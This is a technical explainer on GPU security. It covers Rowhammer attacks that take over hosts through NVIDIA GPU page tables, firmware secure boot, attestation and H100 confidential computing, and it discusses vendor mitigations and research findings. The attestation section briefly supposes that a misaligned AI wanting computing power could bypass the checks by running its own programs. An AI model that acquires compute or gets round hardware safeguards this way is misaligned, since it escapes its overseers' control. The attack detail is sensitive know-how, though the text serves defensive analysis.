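The 2017 attackers needed kernel access before they could start. Four papers from 2026 describe attacks that need only permission to run a GPU program, and in all four the attacker gains control of the host.

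They rely on Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Opening a row rapidly and repeatedly makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak, and eventually a bit flips from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Chips are designed to prevent this by detecting rows that are opened unusually often and refreshing their neighbours early. Attackers overwhelm this tracking by opening many decoy rows as well.

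Researchers had studied Rowhammer on CPU memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU and showed that they could damage a model's accuracy. The 2026 attacks target the GPU's page tables instead. These tables are in GPU memory, and each entry contains a physical page number and a field that selects either GPU memory or main memory. A well-placed flip can redirect one of the attacker's entries to a page of the tables themselves. The attacker's program can then write its own entries and access all of the GPU's memory. By changing the field, it can also direct the GPU's requests to main memory, where what they can reach depends on whether the IOMMU is on.

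| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | IOMMU during the attack on the host | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Off | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | On | Off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | On | On |

The flip counts come from a comparison in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Each team's counts are from its own A6000, with error correction off.

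*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, has the broadest evidence that the problem is common. The researchers tested 25 cards and caused flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, a workstation card that cloud providers also offer, but on none of eight cards from the later Ada generation. Individual cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per GB in six-hour runs. Once the researchers had found a suitable flip on a card, the attack took 63.2 seconds on average to gain access to all of the host's memory.

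In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues also found over 1,100 bit flips on an ordinary gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* gives the exact figures as 1,171 on that card and 202 on an RTX A6000. GeForge corrupts a page directory one level above the page tables that GDDRHammer targets, with much the same result.

Turning on the IOMMU would have blocked the way these two attacks took over the host. But it may well be off, since Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes it as disabled by default in the BIOS settings, which the host's firmware applies at start-up.

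GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU limited the GPU to the pages of main memory that the driver had opened to it, but the attack needed only those pages. Lin and colleagues found 34 bit flips in six memory banks of one A6000, nine of them usable. Finding each usable flip took about three hours, and taking over the GPU's memory then took 17 seconds on average.

The driver has to open some pages of memory to the GPU so that the GPU can report events and errors. Normally only privileged parts of the GPU write these reports, and the driver trusted them. The researchers changed the length in one message, which made the driver copy too much data and overwrite its own memory. They used this corruption to write to the kernel's memory and gain root access. The IOMMU worked correctly throughout, because every write from the GPU went to a permitted page. The attack requires some knowledge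 of the kernel's memory layout, which the researchers assumed an attacker could get by other known methods.

This part of GPUBreach does not depend on a particular card. It worked with drivers from version 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and the team reproduced it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card by simulating the bit flips. They found dozens of places where the driver used unchecked values from the GPU. Checking those values would stop this route to the host, but it would not protect the GPU's other users.

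GPUThor targeted the remaining defence, error-correcting memory (ECC). NVIDIA's workstation cards can store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets them repair one flipped bit and detect two. This takes up 6.25% of memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Earlier GPU attacks caused too few flips to get past ECC. GPUThor opens the rows next to its target far more often than it opens the decoy rows. On the most vulnerable card, an A5000, it caused 377,552 flips per GB.

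With ECC off, the attack took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes on each of the four models, including the search for a usable flip. On an A6000 with ECC on, the search took about four days, and the final step then took less than two minutes.

In the ECC tests, the team recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. The missed error was three bits flipping at once, which the card treated as a single error and tried to repair, flipping a fourth. The attack that reached root with both ECC and the IOMMU on depended on this triple flip. Detected errors were less useful to an attacker, but the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs after one, which is long enough to take over the host if the IOMMU is off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable places for an attack. Detected errors also crash the GPU, so an attacker can at least keep knocking it out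 of service, about once an hour on the A6000.

I would not read this as a reason to leave either protection off.

Together they lengthened the attack from about a minute to days and made it depend on a rare error. But Lin and colleagues found in GPUBreach that two cloud providers offered A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default, and the provider that rented cards to the GPUThor team did not let customers turn ECC on.

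NVIDIA's July 2025 security notice on Rowhammer recommends enabling ECC. After the GPUBreach team reported its attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update the notice. The GPUThor team reported its findings on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked the team to keep them private until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a new notice.

None of the four papers shows an attack on a GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in the A100, the H100 and other cards used to train large AI models. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on an A30, which has HBM2, and got no bit flips. They also got none on several server cards with other memory, including the A10, L4 and L40. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a web page about GDDRHammer and GeForge, lists the A100 and H100 as currently unaffected and suggests that error correction inside their memory chips hides single flips.

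That is reassuring, but it isn't proof. Each type of memory needs its own attack pattern, so a failed attempt may only mean that nobody has found the right one. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that caused Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, and the GPUBreach paper notes that NVIDIA's notice covers the Hopper and Blackwell generations.

### Why one compromised host exposes all its GPUs

The Rowhammer attacks start on a GPU and end on the host. From there, the attacker can reach every other GPU in the machine over the bus. An attacker who has root access or can write to the kernel's memory controls the driver, the CPU's page tables and the IOMMU's tables, which serve all the GPUs that the operating system manages.

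An attacker who takes over the host through one vulnerable card could also run programs on cards that don't have the same weakness. If a server held one vulnerable card and seven with HBM, the attacker could send programs to the seven in the normal way, through their BAR windows and command queues. The HBM would not protect them, because the attacker would no longer need to flip bits.

Letting a host load only signed kernel code would not reliably prevent this either, because GPUBreach changes the memory of a kernel that is already running. Lin and colleagues found that the same flaw could make the kernel call functions the attacker chooses.

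How far the damage spreads depends on where the driver runs. Containers, a common way to share GPU servers, all use the host's kernel, so an attack from one container can expose every other container's GPUs. If each customer has a virtual machine with its own assigned GPU, the driver runs inside the guest. An attack like GPUBreach would then take over the guest's kernel, but the hypervisor's second-level tables and the IOMMU would still separate the attacker from other customers' GPUs.

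## Signed firmware, secure boot and attestation

Firmware sets up nearly every protection inside a GPU. It closes registers to the host, marks off the protected region of GPU memory and manages the chip's resources. An attacker who replaced the firmware could switch these protections off or bypass them. The IOMMU would still limit what such a GPU could reach in main memory, but it has no effect on what happens inside the GPU.

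*MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack of this kind on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are part of many mobile chips. Several research designs try to protect a Mali GPU's data from the device's operating system. The data passes through the untrusted driver encrypted, and a small trusted layer decrypts it in memory the operating system cannot access. But the operating system also supplies the firmware for the GPU's control processor, which the GPU never checks.

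The researchers first made altered firmware write a test value to ordinary memory, then to protected memory, and both writes succeeded. Their full attack waited for the trusted layer to decrypt the data, then read it directly. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports a theft rate of over 40 MB per second and notes that the same method can falsify an AI model's answers while the device seems to work normally.

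A signature check would have stopped the altered firmware from loading. Hasan proposes adding one to the device's most privileged software, along with a version check and a lock on the firmware's memory. The check took 1.34 milliseconds on average, but Hasan ran it only in emulation. Code size may be the harder problem, because moving the firmware-related code into the trusted layer of these designs would greatly enlarge the trusted base, the set of components that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Lu and colleagues put the firmware-related code at about 60,000 lines, compared with about 5,000 for the trusted layer.

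### How an H100 starts

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs check their own firmware. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how the GPUs' protections grew over four generations. The V100 authenticated its firmware, and the T4 also encrypted it, which made it harder for attackers to search for flaws. Ampere systems added a separate chip that could reject firmware NVIDIA had revoked. Hopper, the H100's generation, added confidential computing.

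The H100 uses secure boot, in which each stage checks the signature on the next stage before letting it run. The chain has to begin with something that no earlier stage checks, the root of trust. An NVIDIA engineer gave the order in a thread about the H100's root of trust on the company's developer forum:

1. On boards that have one, an external root of trust starts first. This is a Microchip CEC1736 controller, separate from the GPU. It controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's permanent firmware, and it checks the firmware for the Foundation Security Processor.
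2. The Foundation Security Processor starts from code in read-only memory inside the GPU. That code checks the processor's firmware again, so on a board with the external controller the firmware has to pass two checks.
3. The GPU System Processor starts next, with firmware that comes from the host.
4. The GPU System Processor then starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe this step, because it happens entirely inside the chip. They found evidence that SEC2 creates the protected region of GPU memory and switches the GPU into confidential computing mode.

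The host has no part in starting the GPU's Foundation Security Processor or in that processor's secure boot. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the processor starts as soon as the GPU has power and has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads.

In the third step, the driver, which an attacker may control, delivers the code that will manage the GPU. The driver places two images in main memory, a small loader and the much larger main firmware. It then sends the Foundation Security Processor the loader's address, a hash of the loader, a public key and a signature. (A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and any change to the data changes the hash.) The Foundation Security Processor copies the loader, verifies its signature and starts it. The loader then copies the main firmware into GPU memory, verifies it there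 and starts it.

The GPU has to copy the firmware image out of main memory before checking it. Otherwise, a compromised host could swap the image after the check but before the GPU fetches it. The host must also be unable to change the firmware after it is loaded. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe hardware that blocks such changes until the next reset.

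The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the chip must already have something to compare the key with. Otherwise, an attacker could make a new pair of keys, sign hostile firmware with the private key and send the public key along with it. A presentation at the Future of Memory and Storage (2025) conference describes one option for secure boot in general, which is to keep a hash of the manufacturer's key in fuses, tiny elements in the chip that the manufacturer can change only once.

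Hopper GPUs such as the H100 give a compromised driver fewer start-up steps to interfere with than Ampere GPUs did. On Ampere, the driver had to extract code from the card's permanent firmware and guide it through several stages on two control processors. On Hopper, one exchange of messages starts the whole sequence.

For Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, the Linux kernel documentation describes the same sequence and states that SEC2 plays no part in starting the GPU System Processor. Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver which suggests that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can also start that processor through a similar process. The two accounts may describe different options. In both, a processor inside the GPU verifies firmware delivered by the host, so the difference matters little for security. Blackwell's larger changes are to encryption on the links between chips.

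A firmware signature does not cover the firmware's settings. The Foundation Security Processor allows several settings to be changed without new firmware, including error correction, the NVLink configuration and confidential computing mode. Each setting has a current value and a stored value that takes effect at the next start. Two H100s with identical, correctly signed firmware can therefore differ in how well they resist an attack, so anyone who relies on a setting has to check it separately.

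### AMD's data-centre GPUs

AMD's brochure for its Instinct MI350 series GPUs lists similar features, namely secure boot, secure update and recovery, and identity and attestation based on DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). In DICE, a device derives its keys from a secret in the chip and a measurement of the code it starts with. For confidential computing, AMD recommends pairing the related MI350P with its EPYC 9005 processors, which support confidential VMs.

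AMD's GPUs also take firmware from the host. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator writes the new image to a special file, which stages it in memory, then reads the same file to start the installation. Lu and colleagues note that AMD documents the processor that schedules work on its GPUs but does not allow modified firmware on it.

The evidence for AMD's version is weaker than the evidence for the H100 because it comes from a brochure that lists features. Gu and colleagues traced the H100's start-up on a real machine and extracted its certificates and reports. The two are hard to compare until someone does the same for an Instinct GPU.

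### What gets past a signature check

With secure boot, the GPU refuses to run firmware that someone has altered or that comes from anyone but the manufacturer. An attacker can still keep the GPU from starting, and neither NVIDIA's confidential computing nor most similar schemes try to prevent that.

Signed firmware can still have bugs, because a signature only shows who released it. The table lists flaws reported in a UAE Cyber Security Council notice on NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper boards and in Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025), which covers a server with AMD's MI300X.

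| Flaw | Where it was | What the attacker needed | What it allowed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | Controller that manages the Hopper board | Administrator access to the server's baseboard management controller | Administrator access to the board's controller, and possibly running code there | Firmware 1.6.0 |
| CVE-2024-0141 | Permanent firmware of the Hopper GPUs | A customer's access to a GPU | Putting the GPU into a bad state, so that it stops working | Firmware 1.6.0 |
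| CVE-2024-21935 | Management controller in the MI300X server | Existing privileges | Deleting files | GPU firmware bundle 24.12 |
| CVE-2024-21936 | Same controller | Existing privileges | Crashing management services | GPU firmware bundle 24.12 |

The first is the most serious, scoring 8.1 out of 10 for severity. It gives an intruder who already controls the baseboard management controller a foothold closer to the GPUs. The second scores 6.8, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025) recorded no exploitation of it. The published effects of these four flaws don't include loading unsigned firmware onto a GPU.

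Vulners' *CVE-2026-34193 GPU DDK* describes a 2026 flaw in how a GPU's firmware translated addresses, which let a compromised host kernel write to the firmware's own memory. The GPU is not one of NVIDIA's or AMD's data-centre models, but on those too, checking a signature at start-up does not help if the attacker can change the firmware once it is running. Fixing the flaw requires a new firmware release that validates the addresses it receives.

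**Old firmware versions** keep their valid signatures, so after a manufacturer fixes a bug, a compromised host can try to load an earlier release and exploit the bug. The usual defence is a security version number, which the Future of Memory and Storage presentation describes as a value held in fuses. Suppose release 5 fixes a serious bug, and the manufacturer raises the security version number from 2 to 3. When the GPU accepts the update, it burns a fuse to record the 3. If the host later supplies release 4, the signature is valid, but the GPU rejects the release because its security version number, 2, is lower than the recorded 3. The host cannot lower the recorded number, because nobody can restore a burned fuse.

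This works only after the GPU has installed the update. A host that never installs release 5 can keep using release 4, so someone outside the machine has to notice that the update is missing.

NVIDIA counts rollback among the attacks its confidential computing should resist. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that Hopper boards that use these features with firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier. This restriction is a drawback when a new release turns out to be faulty. Version 1.6.0, which fixed the two Hopper flaws in the table, had a known problem in one multi-GPU mode that could make a GPU drop off the bus during start-up, and NVIDIA recommends 1.7.0 for that mode.

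**A stolen signing key** would be worse than either. The thief could sign hostile firmware that every GPU relying on that key would accept, and could give it any version number, so rollback protection would not help. Hasan's design assumes that the manufacturer keeps its private keys offline, inside hardware built to hold them. If a key is stolen anyway, new firmware alone may not be enough, because the GPUs also have to stop trusting the old key. They can do that only if the manufacturer built in a way to replace the key before it sold the chips.

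Unlike firmware, GPU programs are normally unsigned and secure boot does not check them, so a compromised host can still send hostile ones to an ordinary H100.

### Attestation, step by step

Secure boot takes place inside the GPU, where a customer cannot see it. A company renting an H100 in someone else's data centre may not want to send its model weights there until it knows that the GPU is genuine and which firmware it runs. Attestation provides evidence of both in a signed report. A program called the verifier checks the report and can run inside the customer's confidential VM or on a remote server.

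For attestation, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 at the factory and keeps only the matching public key. According to Nertney, it destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the GPU, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device.

The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key rather than this identity key. At each full reset, it derives a new attestation key pair from a secret in its fuses and measurements of some of its firmware, so different firmware would produce different keys. (A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware or of some settings.) The identity key signs a certificate for the new attestation key, which links the two keys.

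The check itself then goes as follows.

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and its identity certificate. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the NVIDIA authority that issued the identity certificate, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority.
2. The verifier discards the root certificate from the driver and uses its own copy. Otherwise a compromised driver could invent a whole family of certificates, complete with a false root.
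3. It confirms that each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above it, and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
4. It sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU has to include this number in the report, so the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The GPU returns the report, signed with the private attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions.
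6. The verifier uses the version numbers to fetch two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the permanent firmware and one for the driver release. Both files have signatures and certificate chains of their own, which the verifier also checks.
7. It compares the measurements in the report with the values that the files allow. If any of them fails to match, the GPU does not pass.
8. If everything passes, the customer's confidential VM can mark the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs can start.

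Each of the 64 records contains a code for the type of measurement, a size and a hash. The NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread described the storage behind them as registers that firmware can extend. In the usual form of this technique, extending a register means hashing its old value together with the new measurement and storing the result:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Code that runs later can add to the history in a register, but it cannot erase an earlier entry or choose the final value. If hostile code ran first and the GPU measured it, the final value would be wrong whatever ran afterwards.

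The sources disagree about which processor signs the report. Gu and colleagues concluded from NVIDIA's patents that SEC2 signs it, while the engineer on the developer forum said that a separate partition of the GPU System Processor's firmware does. A customer has to trust both processors either way, because both belong to the trusted base.

The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists more than 20 results that the verifier returns. Besides the checks above, they show whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging tools are enabled. A customer should check these two results as well as the overall verdict, because debugging tools can expose what a GPU is doing.

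NVIDIA can place a certificate on hold instead of revoking it outright. The verifier's output then includes a warning, and the customer has to decide whether to keep using a firmware version that NVIDIA has put in doubt.

### Who runs the verifier

A verifier inside the confidential VM is quick to set up, but it is only as trustworthy as that VM. NVIDIA also runs a remote verifier, which rejects a repeated random number for the same GPU for 24 hours, although Nertney notes that each server instance keeps a record of only the numbers it has handled itself. The customer's own check that the number is fresh therefore still matters.

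Intel's Trust Authority verifier can check the CPU and the GPU together. For the GPU, it forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's service and copies the response into its own signed result. This is convenient, but it doesn't verify the GPU independently of NVIDIA.

Some organisations cannot let their machines contact an outside service. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. Stored data goes out of date, so an offline verifier may accept a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA revoked after the last update.

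All these arrangements depend on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. Gu and colleagues could extract the reports and follow the checks, and a matching hash shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released. But outsiders can't confirm that this firmware is harmless, because they don't have its source code.

A mismatch doesn't always mean an attack. An NVIDIA advisory describes Hopper GPUs that failed attestation after a legitimate repair. Technicians had permanently switched off faulty memory channels by burning fuses, which changed the measurements, and several driver releases in the 550 series did not recognise the new values. Version 550.127.05 fixed this.

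NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to reset a GPU that fails attestation, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the GPU if it still fails. The advice is sensible, but staff who have seen a few harmless failures may be tempted to keep using a GPU that still fails.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report is strong evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU produced it in response to this request, that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate, and that the measured firmware and settings match approved values. Checking the report would expose a fake GPU, altered firmware or an old release that the customer no longer accepts. It may even expose firmware signed with a stolen key, because the thief would also have to get matching reference values accepted, and those have separate certificates.

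NVIDIA's GPU attestation does not cover the driver on the host, although one of its two reference files is misleadingly labelled "driver". A developer studying the H100 assumed that this file covered NVIDIA's driver in the operating system, but reported in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* that the check still passed with a modified driver loaded. A reply explained that the measurements cover the GPU's permanent firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself.

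The driver sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU, so its integrity matters. Evidence of that integrity has to come from the CPU's side, where a confidential VM can produce its own report covering the software it started with. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a remote party checks an Intel CPU's report together with the GPU's before the work begins. A valid GPU report does not make up for a false CPU report, which someone could produce with stolen signing keys, for example.

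The report also doesn't cover the GPU's **later behaviour**. The measurements show what the GPU loaded and how it was set up. If an attacker then exploits a bug in the running firmware, as the 2026 flaw allowed on another make of GPU, the stored hashes may not change. Requesting a new report every hour would detect a GPU that had restarted with different firmware, but could easily miss this kind of attack. An attacker who took over the part of the firmware that signs the reports might be able to forge them.

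The attestation report's 64 records also don't establish where the machine is, so a customer who needs the GPU to be in a particular country or building can't use them to confirm it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out this gap in NVIDIA's scheme and proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in the timing of its memory and adding evidence of its place on the network.

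The most important omission for this report is the program running on the GPU. The records describe firmware, fuses and settings, so an H100 running an approved language model and one running malware can produce the same measurements. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes extending attestation to the properties of AI models, using a confidential VM together with an H100. A remote party would then learn more about the work itself, but the GPU's own report would still cover only its configuration, and the evidence about the model would depend on the confidential VM.

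Attestation also does not prevent anything by itself. The host's administrator can turn off confidential computing mode, reset the GPU and run any program on it as on an ordinary card. A remote customer would see that the GPU fails the check and could refuse to send any weights or data. This works against an attacker who wants the customer's weights or data. But an attacker who only wants computing power, as a misaligned AI might, may already have its own weights and programs and does not need to pass the check.

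## How confidential computing shuts the host out of GPU memory

With confidential computing mode on, a compromised host cannot access the programs and data in GPU memory or most of the GPU's registers. The GPU takes its work from one confidential VM, and most of the traffic between them that the host can observe is encrypted. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can still reset the GPU or cut its power, but has no ordinary way to add a program to a job that is already running.

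All this depends on the confidential VM, which keeps full control of the GPU. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the CPU features that protect such VMs, several times using only software.

### What the host can no longer reach

NVIDIA introduced the full design with the H100. The design needs a CPU that supports confidential VMs, through AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) or Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the confidential VM, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside that VM.

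When the GPU starts in confidential computing mode, its firmware sets aside most of GPU memory as the protected region. Programs, weights and results are stored there unencrypted, so the compute cores can work on them at full speed. The host can still access the small remainder. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) says this memory is used for encrypted command buffers and encrypted data moving between GPUs.

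A firewall on the PCIe side stops the CPU from reading or writing the protected region through the BAR windows. It also hides most of the registers in BAR0, leaving the host a few for tasks such as resetting the GPU. A second firewall keeps neighbouring GPUs out of the region over NVLink. The baseboard management controller, another possible way in, gets only general information about the card's health, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The GPU's hardware debugging port and performance counters are disabled.

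Other rules stop data from leaking out. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the GPU blocks that engine from accessing any other memory, so a faulty program cannot copy a model's weights to a place where the host could read them. The copy engines move bulk data in and out of the region, encrypting what leaves and decrypting and checking what enters. GPU programs can no longer read main memory directly over the bus, so the driver moves that data through encrypted staging buffers instead.

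The host still chooses the mode, but a change takes effect only after a reset, which erases the GPU's memory and keys. The BAR windows stay completely blocked until the erasure finishes. The GPU also accepts only one driver load per start, and locks itself when the confidential VM shuts down. The host therefore cannot load its own driver after a customer leaves and read what remains.

Confidential computing has a developer mode in addition to "on" and "off", and NVIDIA's accounts of it differ. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides describe the protections as off, while Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption stays on and only the performance counters become available. The attestation report records the mode, so a customer can refuse any GPU in developer mode without working out which account is right.

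The A100 had an earlier, weaker version called Ampere Protected Memory, which NVIDIA adapted from a feature that kept decoded films from being copied. Microsoft offered it as a limited preview in 2022. It kept data secret but did not protect code, so a host could still change the program that the GPU ran. The virtual machine was not a confidential VM either.

### Session keys

Before any work starts, the driver and the GPU need keys that the host does not have, although the host carries every message between them. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol that includes a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the simplest form of that exchange, both sides use the same number g and work modulo a large prime. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a, and the GPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own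 secret, so both get g^(ab). The host can read g^a and g^b but cannot feasibly compute g^(ab) from them.

The GPU also proves its identity with the certificates described in the previous section. Without that proof, a hostile host could agree on one key with the driver and another with the GPU, then alter anything that passed between them.

Both sides derive further keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four, one for each direction of traffic with each half of the driver. The GPU System Processor and SEC2 have six each.

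### Why an altered or repeated message fails

NVIDIA encrypts this traffic with AES-GCM, a standard form of authenticated encryption. It uses a 256-bit key K and a 96-bit number N, which must be different for every message under the same key. Write E(N, i) for the 16 bytes that the AES cipher produces from K, N and a block number i. The sender splits the message P into 16-byte blocks P₁ to Pₘ and computes the encrypted blocks as

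Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(N, i + 1)

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The sender then computes a tag T:

T = (C₁·H^(m+1) ⊕ … ⊕ Cₘ·H² ⊕ L·H) ⊕ E(N, 1)

Here L records the message's length, H is a secret value that depends only on K, and the multiplication is defined specially for 128-bit blocks. The receiver uses its own copies of K and N to compute a tag from the encrypted blocks that arrived. If this tag differs from T, the receiver rejects the message.

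GPU programs need the tag because encryption alone would not stop a host from replacing one. Many programs come from libraries that anyone can download, so the host may know P exactly. It could then send C ⊕ P ⊕ P*, which decrypts to a program P* of the host's choice, without learning the key. But the new program needs a new tag, and the host cannot work out how the tag should change without knowing H. For a 4 KB program and a full 128-bit tag, a guess would succeed about once in 2¹²⁰ attempts.

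N protects against repeated messages. Each end keeps its own count and raises it after every message. Suppose the host records message 7 and delivers it again when the GPU expects message 12. The recorded tag includes E(7, 1), but the GPU computes a tag with E(12, 1), so the tags don't match. The same check catches a missing message, because if the host withholds message 12 and delivers message 13, the GPU checks message 13 as number 12 and rejects it.

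If two messages were encrypted with the same key and the same N, an attacker could XOR the ciphertexts to cancel the encryption and get P ⊕ P′, the XOR of the two plaintexts. NVIDIA's software avoids this by replacing the key before the values of N run out.

### From the confidential VM to the compute cores

The vector addition program from the first section now takes a longer route:

1. The driver prepares the machine code inside the confidential VM's private memory. If the program arrives as PTX, the translation happens there too, where the hypervisor cannot tamper with the compiler.
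2. The driver encrypts the code with a copy engine's session key and computes the tag.
3. It writes both to a staging buffer. The host can read, change or delete anything in this buffer.
4. The copy engine fetches the buffer's contents over PCIe by DMA.
5. It checks the tag. If the tag is right, it writes the decrypted code into the protected region. If not, the transfer fails with an error.
6. The driver sends the arguments, launch settings and commands through a protected launch path.
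7. The compute cores fetch the program from the protected region and run it.
8. A copy engine encrypts the sum and sends it to a staging buffer. The driver checks and decrypts it inside the confidential VM.

Step 6 is difficult because the command queue must be in the protected region to keep the host from rewriting it, but the firewall on the BAR windows also keeps out the confidential VM. The driver therefore can't write commands into the queue as it would on an ordinary GPU.

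Gu and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA solves this for unified memory, in which the driver moves data between processors automatically. The driver first sends a batch of commands through SEC2, the GPU's security processor. The commands are readable but signed with a session key, and SEC2 checks the signature before acting on them. The commands set up 16 launch channels whose queues are inside the protected region.

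Each launch channel alternates between two sets of instructions. The first set never changes and decrypts the second into the protected region. The second set decrypts the driver's commands and starts them on another copy engine. A partner channel then advances the launch channel to its next cycle. Once these channels are running, the driver can leave its encrypted commands in a staging buffer, and the GPU fetches them itself.

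Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe a secure launch path for CUDA's command buffers and GPU programs too, but without this level of detail.

### What the IBM and Ohio State study found

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University carried out the most detailed outside examination of this design. They assigned one H100 to a confidential VM on a server with AMD EPYC 9634 processors and modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's software to record what passed between the VM and the GPU.

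The first experiment tested the firewall. A program acting as a hostile host read all 16 MB of BAR0 four bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| Result of the read | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned values fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain what the remaining fields do and why the host needs them. A zero in the scan may mean that the firewall hid a register or that no register exists at that address. The program also only read registers, so the scan doesn't show which ones a host could still write to, and write access matters more for taking control of a GPU.

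The team then identified six paths by which data travels between the confidential VM and the GPU.

| Data path | Protection | What stayed exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Management requests to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents | Queue positions, memory addresses and request headers |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Encrypted contents | Hints about size, from timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that moves when a new fault arrives |
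| Unified memory | Encrypted commands, with the main queues in the protected region | The queue and completion signals of the SEC2 channel that sets up the rest |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves, and the completion signals |
| CUDA | Encryption and signing keys present | Unknown |

The timing leak looks minor. The team timed 4,394 transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host that measures transfer times could estimate transfer sizes. Faults are rare enough that the host learns little from the exposed pointer.

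The management requests are a bigger concern. Their contents are encrypted, but the host can overwrite each queue's read and write positions, which are stored unencrypted in shared memory. Gu and colleagues argue that an attacker could use these positions to make the GPU handle requests out of order, repeat one or skip one. A request's header can also reveal what kind of request it is.

The study describes this manipulation as possible but does not report a completed attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur present the message counter as a general defence against replay. If it covers these requests, a repeated or reordered one should fail its tag check, and the attacker would cause an error instead of issuing a false command. Someone would need to try the attack to find out. Gu and colleagues recommend also encrypting the queue positions, which would remove the doubt.

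Signatures limit the harm on the unified memory path. The host can change an entry in the SEC2 queue to point to a command buffer the host wrote. But SEC2 checks the signature on the commands before running them, and the host lacks the key to produce a valid one. At most, the host might point SEC2 to commands that the driver signed earlier. Whether that would work depends on whether the signatures also cover a counter.

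Erasing memory has a similar gap. SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt, so it sends an unencrypted report when it finishes erasing, and the host can forge that report. The driver might then reuse memory that still holds old data. The firewall would still keep the host from reading that memory directly, so the more likely risk is that one program could see data left behind by another in the same VM.

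The CUDA path carries the GPU programs themselves, but the team could inspect it least because NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the software that runs it. They replaced the encryption library that this software uses and saw it obtain keys for the copy engines and SEC2. They could not follow a program launch from start to finish, and they describe their account of how the arguments and launch settings travel as reasoned speculation. The claim that a host cannot tamper with a launch therefore rests mainly on NVIDIA's statements and on the CUDA path's resemblance to the unified memory path.

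The study reports no case in which the host read a customer's data from the protected region or ran its own program there. The team disclosed all its findings to NVIDIA.

### Why the GPU is only as safe as the confidential VM

The GPU accepts any message with a valid tag, and anyone who has K and the current N can compute one. Both are in the confidential VM's memory, along with the driver and the unencrypted data. An attacker who can read and change that memory could send the GPU a hostile program through the same steps as the vector addition, and the copy engine would decrypt it without an error. Hostile software already running inside the VM could do the same.

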